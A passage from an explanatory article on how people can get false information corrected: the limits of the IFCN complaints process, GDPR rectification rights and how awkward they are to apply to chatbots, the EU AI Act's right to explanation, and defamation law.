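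If a publisher doesn't resolve a complaint, the complainant can't appeal to the IFCN over the facts. IFCN's *Complaints Policy* leaves individual complaints to the publisher and any press regulator it belongs to. The network considers only whether the publisher has broken its code, and it can suspend or expel a serious offender. The risk of these penalties gives publishers a reason to take complaints seriously, but it doesn't get a particular article changed.

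Having a procedure also doesn't guarantee a good correction. *Beyond compliance* (Brautović, Grkeš Tošović and John, 2026) analysed corrections by members of the European Fact-Checking Standards Network, which has its own code. Many followed the required procedure without meeting the standards in substance.

### Legal rights

The law mostly protects people from false statements about themselves, and it gives readers no general right to make an AI company correct other false statements.

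In the European Union, Article 16 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand that inaccurate personal data about them be corrected. The organisation holding the data normally has to respond within a month. It must also pass the correction on to anyone to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Anyone dissatisfied can complain to a data protection authority.

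The right applies only to information about identifiable living people. A person whom a chatbot falsely names as a criminal could use it, but neither MSNBC nor a viewer could have used it to correct the date of MSNBC's footage. It is also awkward to apply to a language model, which has no single entry for a person that the company can edit. If the company blocks one false sentence, the model may still produce the same claim in other words.

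The EU's AI Act includes a right to an explanation, but only for certain decisions about people that rely on high-risk AI systems, for example in hiring or lending. This right does not cover a chatbot's answer about a photograph.

Defamation law can help a person or company whose reputation has been damaged by a false statement. The rules differ between countries, and a case can take years and cost far more than most people can afford. A false claim that a broadcaster faked its coverage might be serious enough to justify a lawsuit, but a wrong date on a stranger's photograph usually would not be.
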